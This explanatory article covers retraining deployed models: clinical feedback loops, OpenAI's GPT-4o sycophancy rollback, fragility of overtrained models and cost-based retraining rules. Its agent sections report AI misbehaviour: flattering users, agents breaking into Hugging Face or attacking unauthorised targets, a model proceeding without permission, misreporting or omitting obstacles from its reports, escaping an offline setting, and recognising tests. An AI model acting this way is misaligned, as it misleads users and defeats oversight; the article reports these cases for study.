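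Colacci and colleagues reviewed patients' records for 100 consecutive alerts and surveyed the clinicians, who disagreed with 34 of the alerts. Clinicians who agreed with an alert were more likely to act on it. The researchers then simulated retraining under various assumptions. In the version closest to what they had observed, an alert gave a patient who would otherwise have died a 10% chance of surviving.

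Each retraining of CHARTwatch changed the AUROC by less than 2%, but the losses added up. Each change was much smaller than in the Boston simulation, even though the Boston simulation assumed fewer successful interventions. This difference suggests that the damage depends heavily on the model, the threshold and the assumed harm from neglect. CHARTwatch may well be safe to retrain once, but perhaps not every few months for years. However, only the alerts and the clinicians' responses came from real use, and 100 alerts are too few to measure a 10% success rate precisely.

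Outside medicine, the 2022 paper on error amplification cites an analysis of the American property website Zillow, whose price estimates appeared to amplify errors in house prices, particularly overestimates. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) examines models trained on internet data, which increasingly includes the outputs of earlier models. In its experiments with images and text, retraining could make a model more useful but also strengthen its biases.

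### Why a good score can mislead the people deciding

Suppose a committee must choose between the first model in the patient example, which predicts 0.6, and the refitted one, which predicts 0.3. It compares them on the latest records, in which 30% of the patients deteriorated. The first model has a mean squared error of 0.30 and the second 0.21, so the committee approves the second. In the next period, 45% of the patients deteriorate. The committee's procedure was sensible, but it could only test which model better described patients treated while the first was in use.

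*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) warns that hospitals may update or even abandon useful models for this reason. In the paper's simulations, the model's true accuracy stayed constant while it prompted doctors to treat more patients. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the measured sensitivity (the share of true cases the model caught) was about 40% too low, and the measured share of alerts that were correct was about 65% too low.

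Self-fulfilling predictions, by contrast, can keep a harmful model's score high. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients even if it ranks them as well after deployment as before, and that a worse ranking can be a sign that the model is helping. A hospital therefore can't tell from the score alone whether the model is harming patients.

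Running a model silently, as Mass General Brigham did with its sepsis model, avoids the distortion because doctors don't act on its predictions, but for the same reason it can't show what will happen once they do. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) also found in simulations that over-trust in a model may delay the detection of a decline in its performance.

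### Recording which predictions doctors followed

The EU's AI Act will require developers of certain high-risk systems that keep learning to limit feedback loops. They first need to know which outcomes the model influenced. Vaid and colleagues recommend recording when doctors act on a prediction. Many hospital systems cannot do this, and the preprint argues that a hospital would have to stop using a model until it could.

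Engineers can use these records in two ways, both with drawbacks. They can add an input for whether doctors acted on an earlier prediction, but in the simulations the models relied on it too much and did worse on new patients. Or they can exclude patients whose doctors acted on a prediction. This makes serious outcomes, already rare, even rarer in the training data and removes many of the patients the model is meant to recognize. Without a record of doctors' actions, engineers may have to exclude everyone the model flagged, which would leave nobody in the patient example.

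In the retraining scenario, these measures did not fully restore specificity. Leaving patients out of the training data worked better against false alarms that come true. In the 2020 simulation, excluding every flagged patient brought the model close to one trained with all the false outcomes removed. Colacci and colleagues also suggest that leaving out flagged patients who did not deteriorate may help, although this removes false alarms as well as successes.

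### Estimating what would have happened without the model

Trying to solve this by adding treatment as an ordinary input can backfire, as Ansari and colleagues explain. Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, so a model may associate treatment with higher risk and raise the predicted risk of the patients whom treatment has protected.

Their alternative is to estimate how many cases the model prevented and add them back. Suppose 100 patients receive an alert and 30 of them deteriorate. If the alerts led doctors to treat 60 of these patients whom they would not otherwise have treated, and treatment prevented deterioration in half of those 60, the model prevented 30 cases. Without the model, 60 of the 100 would have deteriorated, so 60% of the alerts were correct, rather than 30%.

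This method recovered the true accuracy in the simulations, but it requires a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect. To get one, researchers have to account for every factor that influences both who receives treatment and who deteriorates, and they can't verify from the data that they have done so. The method also assumes that the model influences doctors only through alerts, and it covers only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient. Ansari and colleagues designed it to monitor a model, though engineers could use the same reasoning to correct training data.

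### Keeping a group without the model

A hospital can avoid most of these assumptions by withholding the model's predictions for a random group of patients. Their outcomes show what happens under ordinary care, and engineers can use them to test and retrain the model.

In the patient example, if the hospital withholds the first model's prediction for 100 patients, 60 of them deteriorate instead of 30. In return, engineers can estimate the untreated risk with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. A smaller group would put fewer people at risk but make the estimate less precise.

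Ansari and colleagues compare this arrangement to a perpetual or recurring randomized trial. They consider it harder to justify once clinicians rely on the model and it is part of standard care. The objection is much weaker when nobody knows whether a model helps, as with Michigan's sepsis alert.

Watching whether patients' outcomes improve is easier, but it does not measure the model's accuracy. Outcomes may stay the same because the predictions are poor, clinicians ignore them, or no effective treatment exists. They may also improve because of the season or a change in medical practice.

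### Retraining less often

Scotland has largely avoided repeatedly retraining SPARRA, a score that estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. Public Health Scotland calculates the score every month for almost the entire population, and general practitioners can use it to plan care. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the third version ran from 2013 to 2023 with the same weights, although each person's score changed as new information arrived.

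Public Health Scotland planned to use the fourth version in the same way. To check whether this was reasonable, Liley and colleagues trained a model with a cutoff date of May 2014 and tested it at five later dates up to May 2017. They found no significant loss of accuracy. But occasional replacement does not remove the feedback loop entirely, because the fourth version was trained on records made between 2013 and 2018, when general practitioners could already see the third version's scores and act on them.

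Leaving a model unchanged also means accepting errors when the environment changes for other reasons. The test covered a few fairly normal years before COVID-19. General practitioners used the third version throughout the pandemic, when its weights were at least seven years old.

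## Language models moved from chat to autonomous work

Public Health Scotland did not change the weights of its risk score for ten years. OpenAI changes the model behind ChatGPT far more often. It launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the next year. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, and OpenAI withdrew that update within days.

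A developer whose language model behaves badly can train it further, redeploy the previous version, or repeat the later stages of training from an earlier checkpoint. The best choice depends on what caused the behaviour and how well the developer can test for it. Testing has become harder as people have started giving these models long tasks to complete alone.

### How OpenAI updates a chat model

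Pretraining adjusts a network's weights to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The result is called a base model. Fine-tuning continues training those weights on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Reinforcement learning, the method behind OpenAI Five, makes the model's own highly rated responses more likely. Developers call all training after pretraining "post-training."

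OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o. Engineers took a base model, fine-tuned it on responses written by people or existing models, and then used reinforcement learning. They tested many small changes to this process separately and combined the promising ones into one candidate model. Such an update seems to start from a checkpoint from before post-training, not from the weights already in use.

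The ratings in reinforcement learning combine several reward signals. These measure, for example, whether a response is correct, safe, helpful, popular with users and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. People set the objective by choosing the signals and deciding how much each one counts.

### An extra reward for pleasing users

In the April update, OpenAI changed how it used feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement). It called this an early assessment and did not isolate the effect of any one change.

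An example with invented numbers shows how a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose someone gives the model a poor business plan, and the model can either assess it candidly or praise it.

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward signal | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Expected user rating | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Total, with 20% weight on user ratings | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Total, with 50% weight on user ratings | 0.60 | 0.70 |

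The flattering answer scores higher once user ratings count for more than 37.5% of the total. With the weights in the last row, further training would make flattery more common, because the algorithm would be optimizing the wrong objective. An earlier checkpoint trained with the same weights would eventually produce just as much flattery, so engineers have to change the reward to fix the cause.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. People may like praise at the time and later regret acting on it, but a rating given right after an answer can't record that regret. OpenAI said it would revise how it used feedback and give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is a better goal in principle but is harder to measure and takes longer to produce data.

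### Favourable tests and uneasy testers

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It also ran safety evaluations, which could block a launch but mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model to check how it behaved. OpenAI also gave the model to a small share of users in an A/B test, which compares how two versions perform in real use.

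The automated results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the evaluations required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

The A/B test was also weak in a more basic way because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had just added to the reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will probably earn more of them, whether or not its answers have improved. The result was therefore weak evidence that the update had avoided the fault this kind of training was likely to cause.

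Some staff testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not explicitly mention sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The update had scored well, and OpenAI released it despite these impressions, citing positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI's account refers to the people who decided only as "we", so it is not known who approved the release or whether any of the uneasy testers could have stopped it.

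The fault also contradicted a written rule. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec had an entire section on avoiding sycophancy. He was concerned that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones the company wanted. The people who wrote the rule had chosen the right objective, but the rewards did not enforce it and the release tests did not check for it.

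### Returning to the previous version

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT's model receives with every conversation. This reduced much of the harm without changing any weights. They started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

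Rollback suited this case because the update had caused the problem and people had already used the previous version for some time. More training would have been slower and riskier, because the engineers would first have had to find which of several combined changes was responsible and then rely on the same tests that had missed the fault.

OpenAI also learned that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than it had seen a year earlier. An overly agreeable answer can do serious harm when someone asks whether to act on a sudden impulse, though it does little when the question is how to word an invitation. This shift in the inputs had little to do with the update, so the restored version faced it too. The rollback removed the extra flattery, but OpenAI still had no release test for how its models handled requests for personal advice.

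OpenAI promised to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, but did not name who would have the final say. It could now block a release over hallucination (making things up), deception, unreliability or unsuitable personality, even if the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B test looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models earlier, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

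### When more pretraining makes correction harder

After a rollback, engineers still have to choose a starting point for the next version. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that the most recent base model can be the wrong choice, even though it has learned from the most text.

They used OLMo-1B, an open language model with about one billion parameters, because its developers had published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. They fine-tuned many of these checkpoints to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each. Later checkpoints were always better before fine-tuning, but afterward the checkpoint trained on three trillion tokens did worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Its score was up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. Overall, it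 performed about as well as a model pretrained on half as many tokens.

Springer and colleagues also fine-tuned the checkpoints to answer questions about images. Checkpoints with more pretraining did better at this new skill but forgot more of what they had known about other subjects. A developer who tested only the new skill would have seen steady progress and missed the forgetting.

The public checkpoints came from a single training run in which the learning rate was gradually falling, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of text. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained their own small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of the same size to each model's weights. The longer a model had trained, the more this noise damaged its predictions of ordinary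 text. Up to a point, the benefit of extra training outweighed the damage. Beyond that point, models that had trained longer performed worse after the noise was added than models that had trained less.

### Why a longer-trained model can be fragile

Their mathematical explanation uses a simple network with two layers and no nonlinear units, which learns one pattern after another, the strongest first. If people add random noise of variance γ² to each weight after training, then learning one more pattern of strength s changes the final error by at least

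(2dγ² − s) × s,

where d is the number of inputs. The second part, s², is the error that the pattern removes. The first part, 2dγ²s, is extra damage, because the network now has another set of weights that noise can disturb.

Suppose the noise makes 2dγ² equal to 1. Learning a pattern of strength 3 removes 9 units of error and adds about 3, so the total error falls. Learning a pattern of strength 0.5 removes 0.25 and adds about 0.5, so the total error rises. Because the network learns the weak patterns last, long training eventually increases the error it will have if someone later disturbs it.

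Springer and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they fine-tuned their small models, although fine-tuning, unlike noise, changes the weights in a chosen direction. A lower learning rate limited the damage but could leave the model with too little of the new skill. They fine-tuned a 30-million-parameter model on six datasets, each time choosing the learning rate that gave the best result on the new task. With enough pretraining, the model's predictions of ordinary text got worse for four of the six datasets, and its results on the new task got worse for two.

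This resembles the loss of plasticity in networks that have trained for too long, but much of the problem here is that fine-tuning destroys more of the model's earlier knowledge. Testing the model before the update reveals neither problem.

It is unclear how far the result applies to the most widely used models. Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in OLMo-7B, which has about seven times as many parameters as OLMo-1B, when it was trained on up to three trillion tokens. OLMo-1B declined after about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter, whereas OLMo-7B was trained on only about 430 per parameter. If the decline depends on this ratio, OLMo-7B would start to decline at around 17 trillion tokens. But two models are not enough to establish such a rule, and the effect may be weaker in large models. The question matters in practice because developers now train small models for a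 very long time. Llama-3-8B, for instance, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter.

A developer can check this directly by fine-tuning several saved checkpoints on the same data and comparing them on both old and new tasks. This takes little compute compared with pretraining, but it requires the earlier checkpoints, which a customer who receives only the finished model doesn't have.

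### Adding new text to an old base model

Other experiments are more favourable to continuing from the last weights. In continued pretraining, a base model trains on a large new body of text with the original next-token objective. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues studied whether this could replace a fresh run on all the old and new text.

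Developers usually lower the learning rate towards zero by the end of pretraining, so a model that resumes training at that rate will learn new text very slowly. Raising the rate again speeds up learning, but the model also forgets the old text faster. Ibrahim and colleagues raised the rate, lowered it again on a new schedule, and mixed some of the old text into the new.

With a model of 405 million parameters, this method matched a fresh run on all the data in final prediction error and in average score on several tests. Including 5% old text was enough for a move from one English collection to another, while the move from English to German used 25%. With a model of ten billion parameters, the method again matched a fresh run in the English comparison and used much less computation.

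These results are compatible with those of Springer and colleagues because the two groups trained and tested their models differently. Ibrahim and colleagues added hundreds of billions of tokens, kept some of the old data in the training mixture and measured the base model. Springer and colleagues made a short, targeted change with little text and then measured what the model retained. A base model could absorb a new year of news well and still be easily damaged when engineers later teach it to follow instructions.

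Later work gives some support to both. The Portuguese model benefited from TinyLlama's weights, but Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' models eventually became slower to learn a new language. Continuing from the last weights seems a good default for adding knowledge if engineers adjust the learning rate and keep the old data. None of these experiments tested whether continuing this way is a good way to correct a model that has learned to deceive or to exceed its instructions.

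### Testing a model that works alone

In a chat, the user can read each answer and reject a bad one before acting on it. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to carry out a task. It may take hundreds of actions before anyone looks. It can do more than the user authorised, and the user may see only its final report, which may leave out what it did.

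Rare mistakes also matter more in long tasks. Suppose an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of exceeding its instructions with each action, and the actions are independent. Over 200 actions, the chance that it does so at least once is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

A test made of single questions and answers would rarely reveal a fault that occurs once in 1,000 replies.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures how often it goes beyond what it is authorised to do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked or used something other than its authorised target in 48% of cases when it ran without the safeguards of the released product. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did so in none of them.

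A result of zero is encouraging, but a model that passes 100 independent trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 3%. The trials also cover only the situations that the testers thought of. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used simulations to test whether the same two models would carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra was more likely to do so than GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests ranked the models in opposite orders, so a developer who relied on only one could easily keep the wrong version.

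### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming product, in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

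The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the decision, said that in some tests GPT-6.1 Astra continued with a project without asking for permission and did not always disclose its actions accurately. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain told the newspaper that the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but the newspaper did not name the evaluations.

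Mint reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had also become less prone to what developers call laziness, or giving up when a task becomes difficult. Jain described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it from doing things it has no permission to do. The two could conflict if a reward counts only finished tasks, because an agent that stops to ask for permission would score no better than one that gives up. More training on such a reward could make the model more useful but less obedient, much as the extra weight on user ratings made GPT-4o both more popular and more sycophantic.

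This time OpenAI acted on unfavourable test results before the model reached the public. It did not need a rollback, because customers could continue to use GPT-6 Astra. The decision is consistent with OpenAI's 2025 promise to let bad behaviour block a launch. But the circumstances were very different, because OpenAI was under scrutiny for several security incidents. The decision therefore doesn't show that the new approval process would have been enough by itself.

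Jain explained the decision, but it is not clear from press reports who made it or whether anyone at OpenAI argued for release. The names of the two evaluations and the model's failure rates are not public, so outsiders cannot judge how much worse the model was. The newspaper described it as more deceptive than its predecessor, but Jain's quoted words are milder.

Some accounts discuss the decision together with an incident on 20 September, when a model in training reached the internet although it was supposed to work offline. OpenAI said this was a different model. But the incident shows how long it can take to stop a system after a problem is detected. A monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but Mint reported that the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later.

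OpenAI held back one model but continued to release others. On 29 September, a day after the announcement, it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that came close to Astra's performance, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price* (Wheatley, 2026).

### What OpenAI released instead

After the September incident, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 17 November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes as better at following users' directions when producing documents and spreadsheets.

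It is unclear how GPT-6.2 Astra relates to the model that OpenAI held back. The engineers may have continued training GPT-6.1 Astra from its last weights, repeated the post-training from the same base model, or used a different base model. Which they did affects what the release shows about whether more training can correct an agent that oversteps its instructions. The new release came 50 days after the announcement, so it seems unlikely that OpenAI pretrained a base model from scratch in that time, but it could already have had one in progress. OpenAI says it restarted a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, a month before it held back GPT-6.1.

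The new model did not solve the whole problem. OpenAI writes in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, especially those of agents at work, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported what it had done. If an agent reports a task as finished without mentioning that it could not run a requested check, the user has no reason to look for the missing check. Leaving out such obstacles is close to one of the two faults for which OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

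That passage compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show how much better GPT-6.2 is than the version OpenAI rejected. A model can meet the standard for approval because its behaviour has improved, because its other qualities make up for a fault, or because the people in charge have changed the standard. Without results for all three versions on the same tests, nobody outside the company can tell which happened.

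The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts even the similar scores. He expects tests to become more misleading as models become more capable, so an unchanged score may mean that behaviour has got worse. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, developers will overestimate how well further training has worked, and they may find the remaining faults only after people have started to rely on the model.

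## How engineers and automated rules decide when to retrain

OpenAI's staff can discuss each new version of a flagship model before they release it. Companies that use machine learning to rank adverts, catch fraud or predict demand may run many smaller models and retrain some of them every day, so their engineers can't discuss every update. They rely on routines instead, and researchers have proposed algorithms that would decide when to retrain.

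### Schedules chosen for convenience

For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers responsible for models in use. A third worked at companies with fewer than 100 employees and a third at companies with 1,000 or more. Their work included models for self-driving cars, banking, chatbots and advertising.

Some teams retrained every few hours and others every few months, but none of the engineers described a scientific method for choosing the interval. One team's training took three to four hours, so it started a new run whenever the last one finished. Another retrained daily because a single daily job was simple to run and meant nobody had to check whether the model was outdated.

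Engineers who retrained often were not very worried about slow drift. They had more trouble with sudden faults in the data, such as missing records or tables whose headers had moved. Retraining is the wrong response to such a fault because the corrupted records may end up in the training data. Some teams could not retrain without new labels. One engineer's labels arrived at least two weeks late, and another had spent two to three years building a process for people to label live data.

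Shankar and colleagues found the 18 engineers through their own contacts and online groups, so the group may not be typical. Still, it is striking that engineers in so many industries chose their retraining schedules for convenience.

### Alarms that engineers ignore

A drift alarm alerts an engineer when recent data differ from older data by more than a set amount. Many of the teams put alarms on every input and output of a model, which produces a lot of false alarms. If a model has 100 inputs and each alarm has a 1% chance of going off on an ordinary day, the chance of at least one false alarm that day is

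1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%,

assuming the alarms are independent.

One engineer said that about 90% of alerts needed no immediate action. Another said that new colleagues dreaded being on call, so two people shared each shift and the newer one mostly asked questions. A third kept drift statistics mainly to explain drops in performance afterwards, and doubted that the statistics could prevent them. None of the teams had found settings that caught real failures without many false alarms. People who see false alarms every day start to silence alerts, and may then miss a real failure.

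### Older models and hand-written rules

When a model failed, the engineers usually wanted an immediate fix and looked for the cause later. Several switched to an older or simpler model. One team kept a second model running and relied on it whenever the main model's performance dropped, until someone fixed the main one.

Others corrected the model's outputs with hand-written rules. For example, a customer-service chatbot might suggest opening hours without having access to the real ones, so the engineers blocked every suggested reply that contained a time. This worked better than trying to retrain the model to give the right answer. A cloud computing engineer described a model that allocated resources alongside fixed rules that protected critical customers, including hospitals at the beginning of the COVID-19 pandemic. People could apply such a rule immediately because they knew which customers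 mattered most, whereas a model would have needed data or a new objective to learn this.

In *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues write that they had expected deployment to need less human supervision.

### Linking a shift to a known event

The engineer on call often did not build the model and may know little about the business that uses it. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) shows why this matters with a model that predicts which customers will leave a web shop. If the shop advertises to young people, the average age of its customers falls, but the model's predictions remain valid. If a competitor advertises to the same group, young customers visit the shop less and become more likely to leave, which makes the model wrong. Both events set off a drift alarm, and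 the shop cannot quickly tell them apart by checking the predictions because it may have to wait a month or a year to see who has left.

The best response also depends on how long the change will last. Leest and colleagues suggest that an earlier version of the model may work when a past situation returns, while full retraining may be needed after a sudden, lasting change. A simpler model may be enough until a brief disturbance passes.

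One proposal is for engineers to ask marketing staff and other experts in advance which events could affect a model. For each event, the experts estimate how likely it is and how the inputs would change, for example that the average customer age would be 18, give or take a year. They can also recommend a response. When an alarm goes off, a program scores each event by comparing how probable the recent data are under that event and under normal conditions. If the data are 12 times as probable under the shop's own campaign, the campaign's score (its Bayes factor) is 12. The engineer sees the scores next to the experts' advice, or the program carries out the advice for the top-scoring event if the score is high enough.

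Leest and colleagues tested only whether the program could identify simulated events. It did best when the experts' estimates were precise and correct, and it still worked with poor estimates if the experts had said they were unsure. It cannot identify an event that nobody listed, such as a pandemic, which few web shops would have listed in 2019. Two events that change the inputs in the same way would also get similar scores, even if only one made the predictions wrong.

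### When retraining pays for itself

Engineers who retrain on a fixed schedule do so whether or not anything has changed. A drift alarm can detect a change, but it doesn't measure whether retraining is worth the money. Cost-based rules compare the cost of retraining with the expected benefit.

Suppose a model has lost two percentage points of accuracy, and each point costs the company 1,000 a day. Retraining costs 20,000 and would recover both points, so it pays for itself after

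20,000 / (2 × 1,000) = 10 days.

If the shift lasts only a week, retraining saves 14,000 and the company loses 6,000 overall. If it lasts 30 days, the company gains 40,000.

Often nobody knows how long a shift will last. Suppose it will last either 7 or 30 days, with probability p of lasting 30. Retraining at once brings an average gain of 40,000p − 6,000(1 − p). The company could instead wait a week and retrain only if the shift continues, for an average gain of 26,000p. Waiting is better if p is below 0.3. Someone who knows that the cause is a week-long strike can therefore make a better decision than a rule based only on the fall in accuracy.

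The calculation also assumes that retraining would recover the lost accuracy, but it may not if the model lacks an important input, as at the kiosk.

### Retraining only for the cases that matter

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) presents a cost-based rule called CARA. In its example, a firm predicts house prices for customers who ask only about mansions. If the price of studio flats changes, a drift alarm may go off, but retraining would hardly improve these customers' predictions.

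CARA estimates the model's error on current requests from recent labelled cases, giving more weight to those that resemble the requests. It then subtracts the same estimate made with the model's training data, so requests that were always hard to answer don't trigger retraining alone. The simplest version retrains when the difference exceeds a threshold. People set the cost of retraining, and a program finds the threshold that would have cost least on past data.

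Mahadevan and Mathioudakis compared CARA with two drift alarms, ADWIN and DDM, on three real datasets. The table shows averages over a range of retraining costs for the simplest version of CARA.

| Data | Accuracy: CARA | ADWIN | DDM | Retrainings: CARA | ADWIN | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 68% | 72% | 73% | 2.4 | 20.0 | 11.6 |
| Flight delays | 60% | 62% | 60% | 27.7 | 24.0 | 10.6 |
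| Forest cover | 66% | 80% | 76% | 16.6 | 43.2 | 26.0 |

They write in their abstract that CARA was more accurate than the drift alarms and retrained less often, but on average it was no more accurate on any of these datasets, and it retrained more often on flight delays. Lower accuracy can be the right choice when retraining is expensive. CARA's total cost was 6% to 26% above the lowest cost possible with hindsight, while the alarms' costs were 57% to 286% above it. But this comparison favours CARA, because the total includes the same estimate of error that CARA uses to make its decisions.

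A rule without a tuned threshold did almost as well. It retrained whenever the estimated loss in the latest batch of data exceeded the cost of retraining, and its total cost was 9% to 26% above the minimum.

### Forecasting a model that does not exist yet

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, forecast how accurate both the current model and its possible replacements would be in later periods. They want to minimize

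α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in all periods,

where α is the cost of retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong. In the earlier example, one percentage point costs 1,000 a day, so 100 points cost 100,000 and α is 0.2 for periods of one day. Lowering the error rate by 0.02 a day again takes ten days to make up for this.

The method needs a few models trained in past periods, about seven in the main experiments. A simple regression learns how their error depends on when they were trained, when they were used, the time in between and how much the data shifted. It then produces a probability distribution for each future error rate. The algorithm uses these distributions to calculate the range of total costs, including those of later decisions, for retraining now and for keeping the current model. It chooses the option with the lower 95th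 percentile, the total cost with an estimated 1-in-20 chance of being exceeded.

This rule guards against rare but expensive outcomes. Suppose keeping the model will most likely cost 50,000, with a 95th percentile of 90,000, while retraining will most likely cost 55,000, with a 95th percentile of 65,000. The algorithm retrains, although keeping the model would probably be cheaper.

Regol and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets and report that it did best on all of them, but their figures show CARA slightly ahead on flight delays. On data about fake reviews, the new method beat CARA by less than 0.1%. On photographs of wild animals, its total cost was 18% below that of the next best method, though with only three trials. The table shows average results for electricity prices at two retraining costs.

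| Method | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost, α = 0.9 | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN alarm | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| CARA | 0.0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| Forecasting method | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Best choice in hindsight | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

The alarm does not depend on cost, so it triggered the same number of retrainings at both costs. The forecasting method adjusted well when retraining was expensive. Its caution protects a company from a costly mistake but may also make the company miss useful updates. When retraining was cheap, the method retrained less than half as often as would have been best, and average accuracy was 75% instead of 83%.

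### Recalibrating, rolling back or asking for help

*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) uses a rule to choose whether to do nothing, recalibrate, retrain, or do both. The rule does nothing after a small shift in the inputs. After a moderate shift, it recalibrates the model if the predicted probabilities have become inaccurate, and after a large shift it retrains the model. Rahman and Tabassum tested the rule on 1.35 million loans, with one decision a year from 2010 to 2018. They assigned a cost of 1 unit to recalibration and 5 to retraining.

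| Policy | AUROC | Average calibration error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 45 |
| Choose by rule | 0.641 | 0.032 | 12 |

The rule achieved more than half of annual retraining's improvement in ranking for about a quarter of the cost. Rahman and Tabassum say that it triggered one retraining and two recalibrations, which should cost 7 units, so their figure of 12 may include the initial training.

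They mainly wanted to keep performance steady from year to year, and the rule did this slightly better than annual retraining. But nine years are too few to be sure, and they seem to have chosen the rule's thresholds using the same nine years. Steadiness is also a questionable goal by itself, because a model that performs equally badly every year would meet it. Many loans take years to be repaid or default, so a real lender would not know all of last year's outcomes when it had to decide whether to retrain.

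*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) offers the widest choice of actions. Its program can recalibrate the model, adjust it slightly using unlabelled data, request labels, retrain it, return to an earlier checkpoint or hand cases to people. To check the model's safety, the program requests labels for a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper limit on the error rate. If this limit is above 20%, it stops relying on the model for selected cases and prepares to roll it back or retrain it.

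The decision depends on the number of labels as well as the number of errors. For a single check with 95% confidence, a standard formula gives an upper limit on the true error rate by adding √(ln 20 / 2n) to the measured rate, where n is the number of labels. With 12 errors in 100 cases, the upper limit is about 24%, so the program would hand cases to people. With 48 errors in 400 cases, the error rate is the same but the limit is 18%, so the model could continue. Lamaakal and colleagues use a stricter formula because the program checks repeatedly.

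On tissue images from several hospitals, the program had no safety violations and cost 24.6 units. Retraining on a schedule had nine violations and cost 41.5 units. Without the label check, the program cost only 18.7 units but had seven violations. These totals depend on the researchers' choice to set the cost of handing cases to people at 0.3 units and the cost of retraining at 12. Those values would be unrealistic in a hospital with no doctors to spare.

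### Learning when to update

An algorithm can also use trial and error to learn when an update is worthwhile. Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, tested one that either postpones an update or fine-tunes the model on the latest batch. It receives a reward when performance improves and a penalty for each update and for the computing time.

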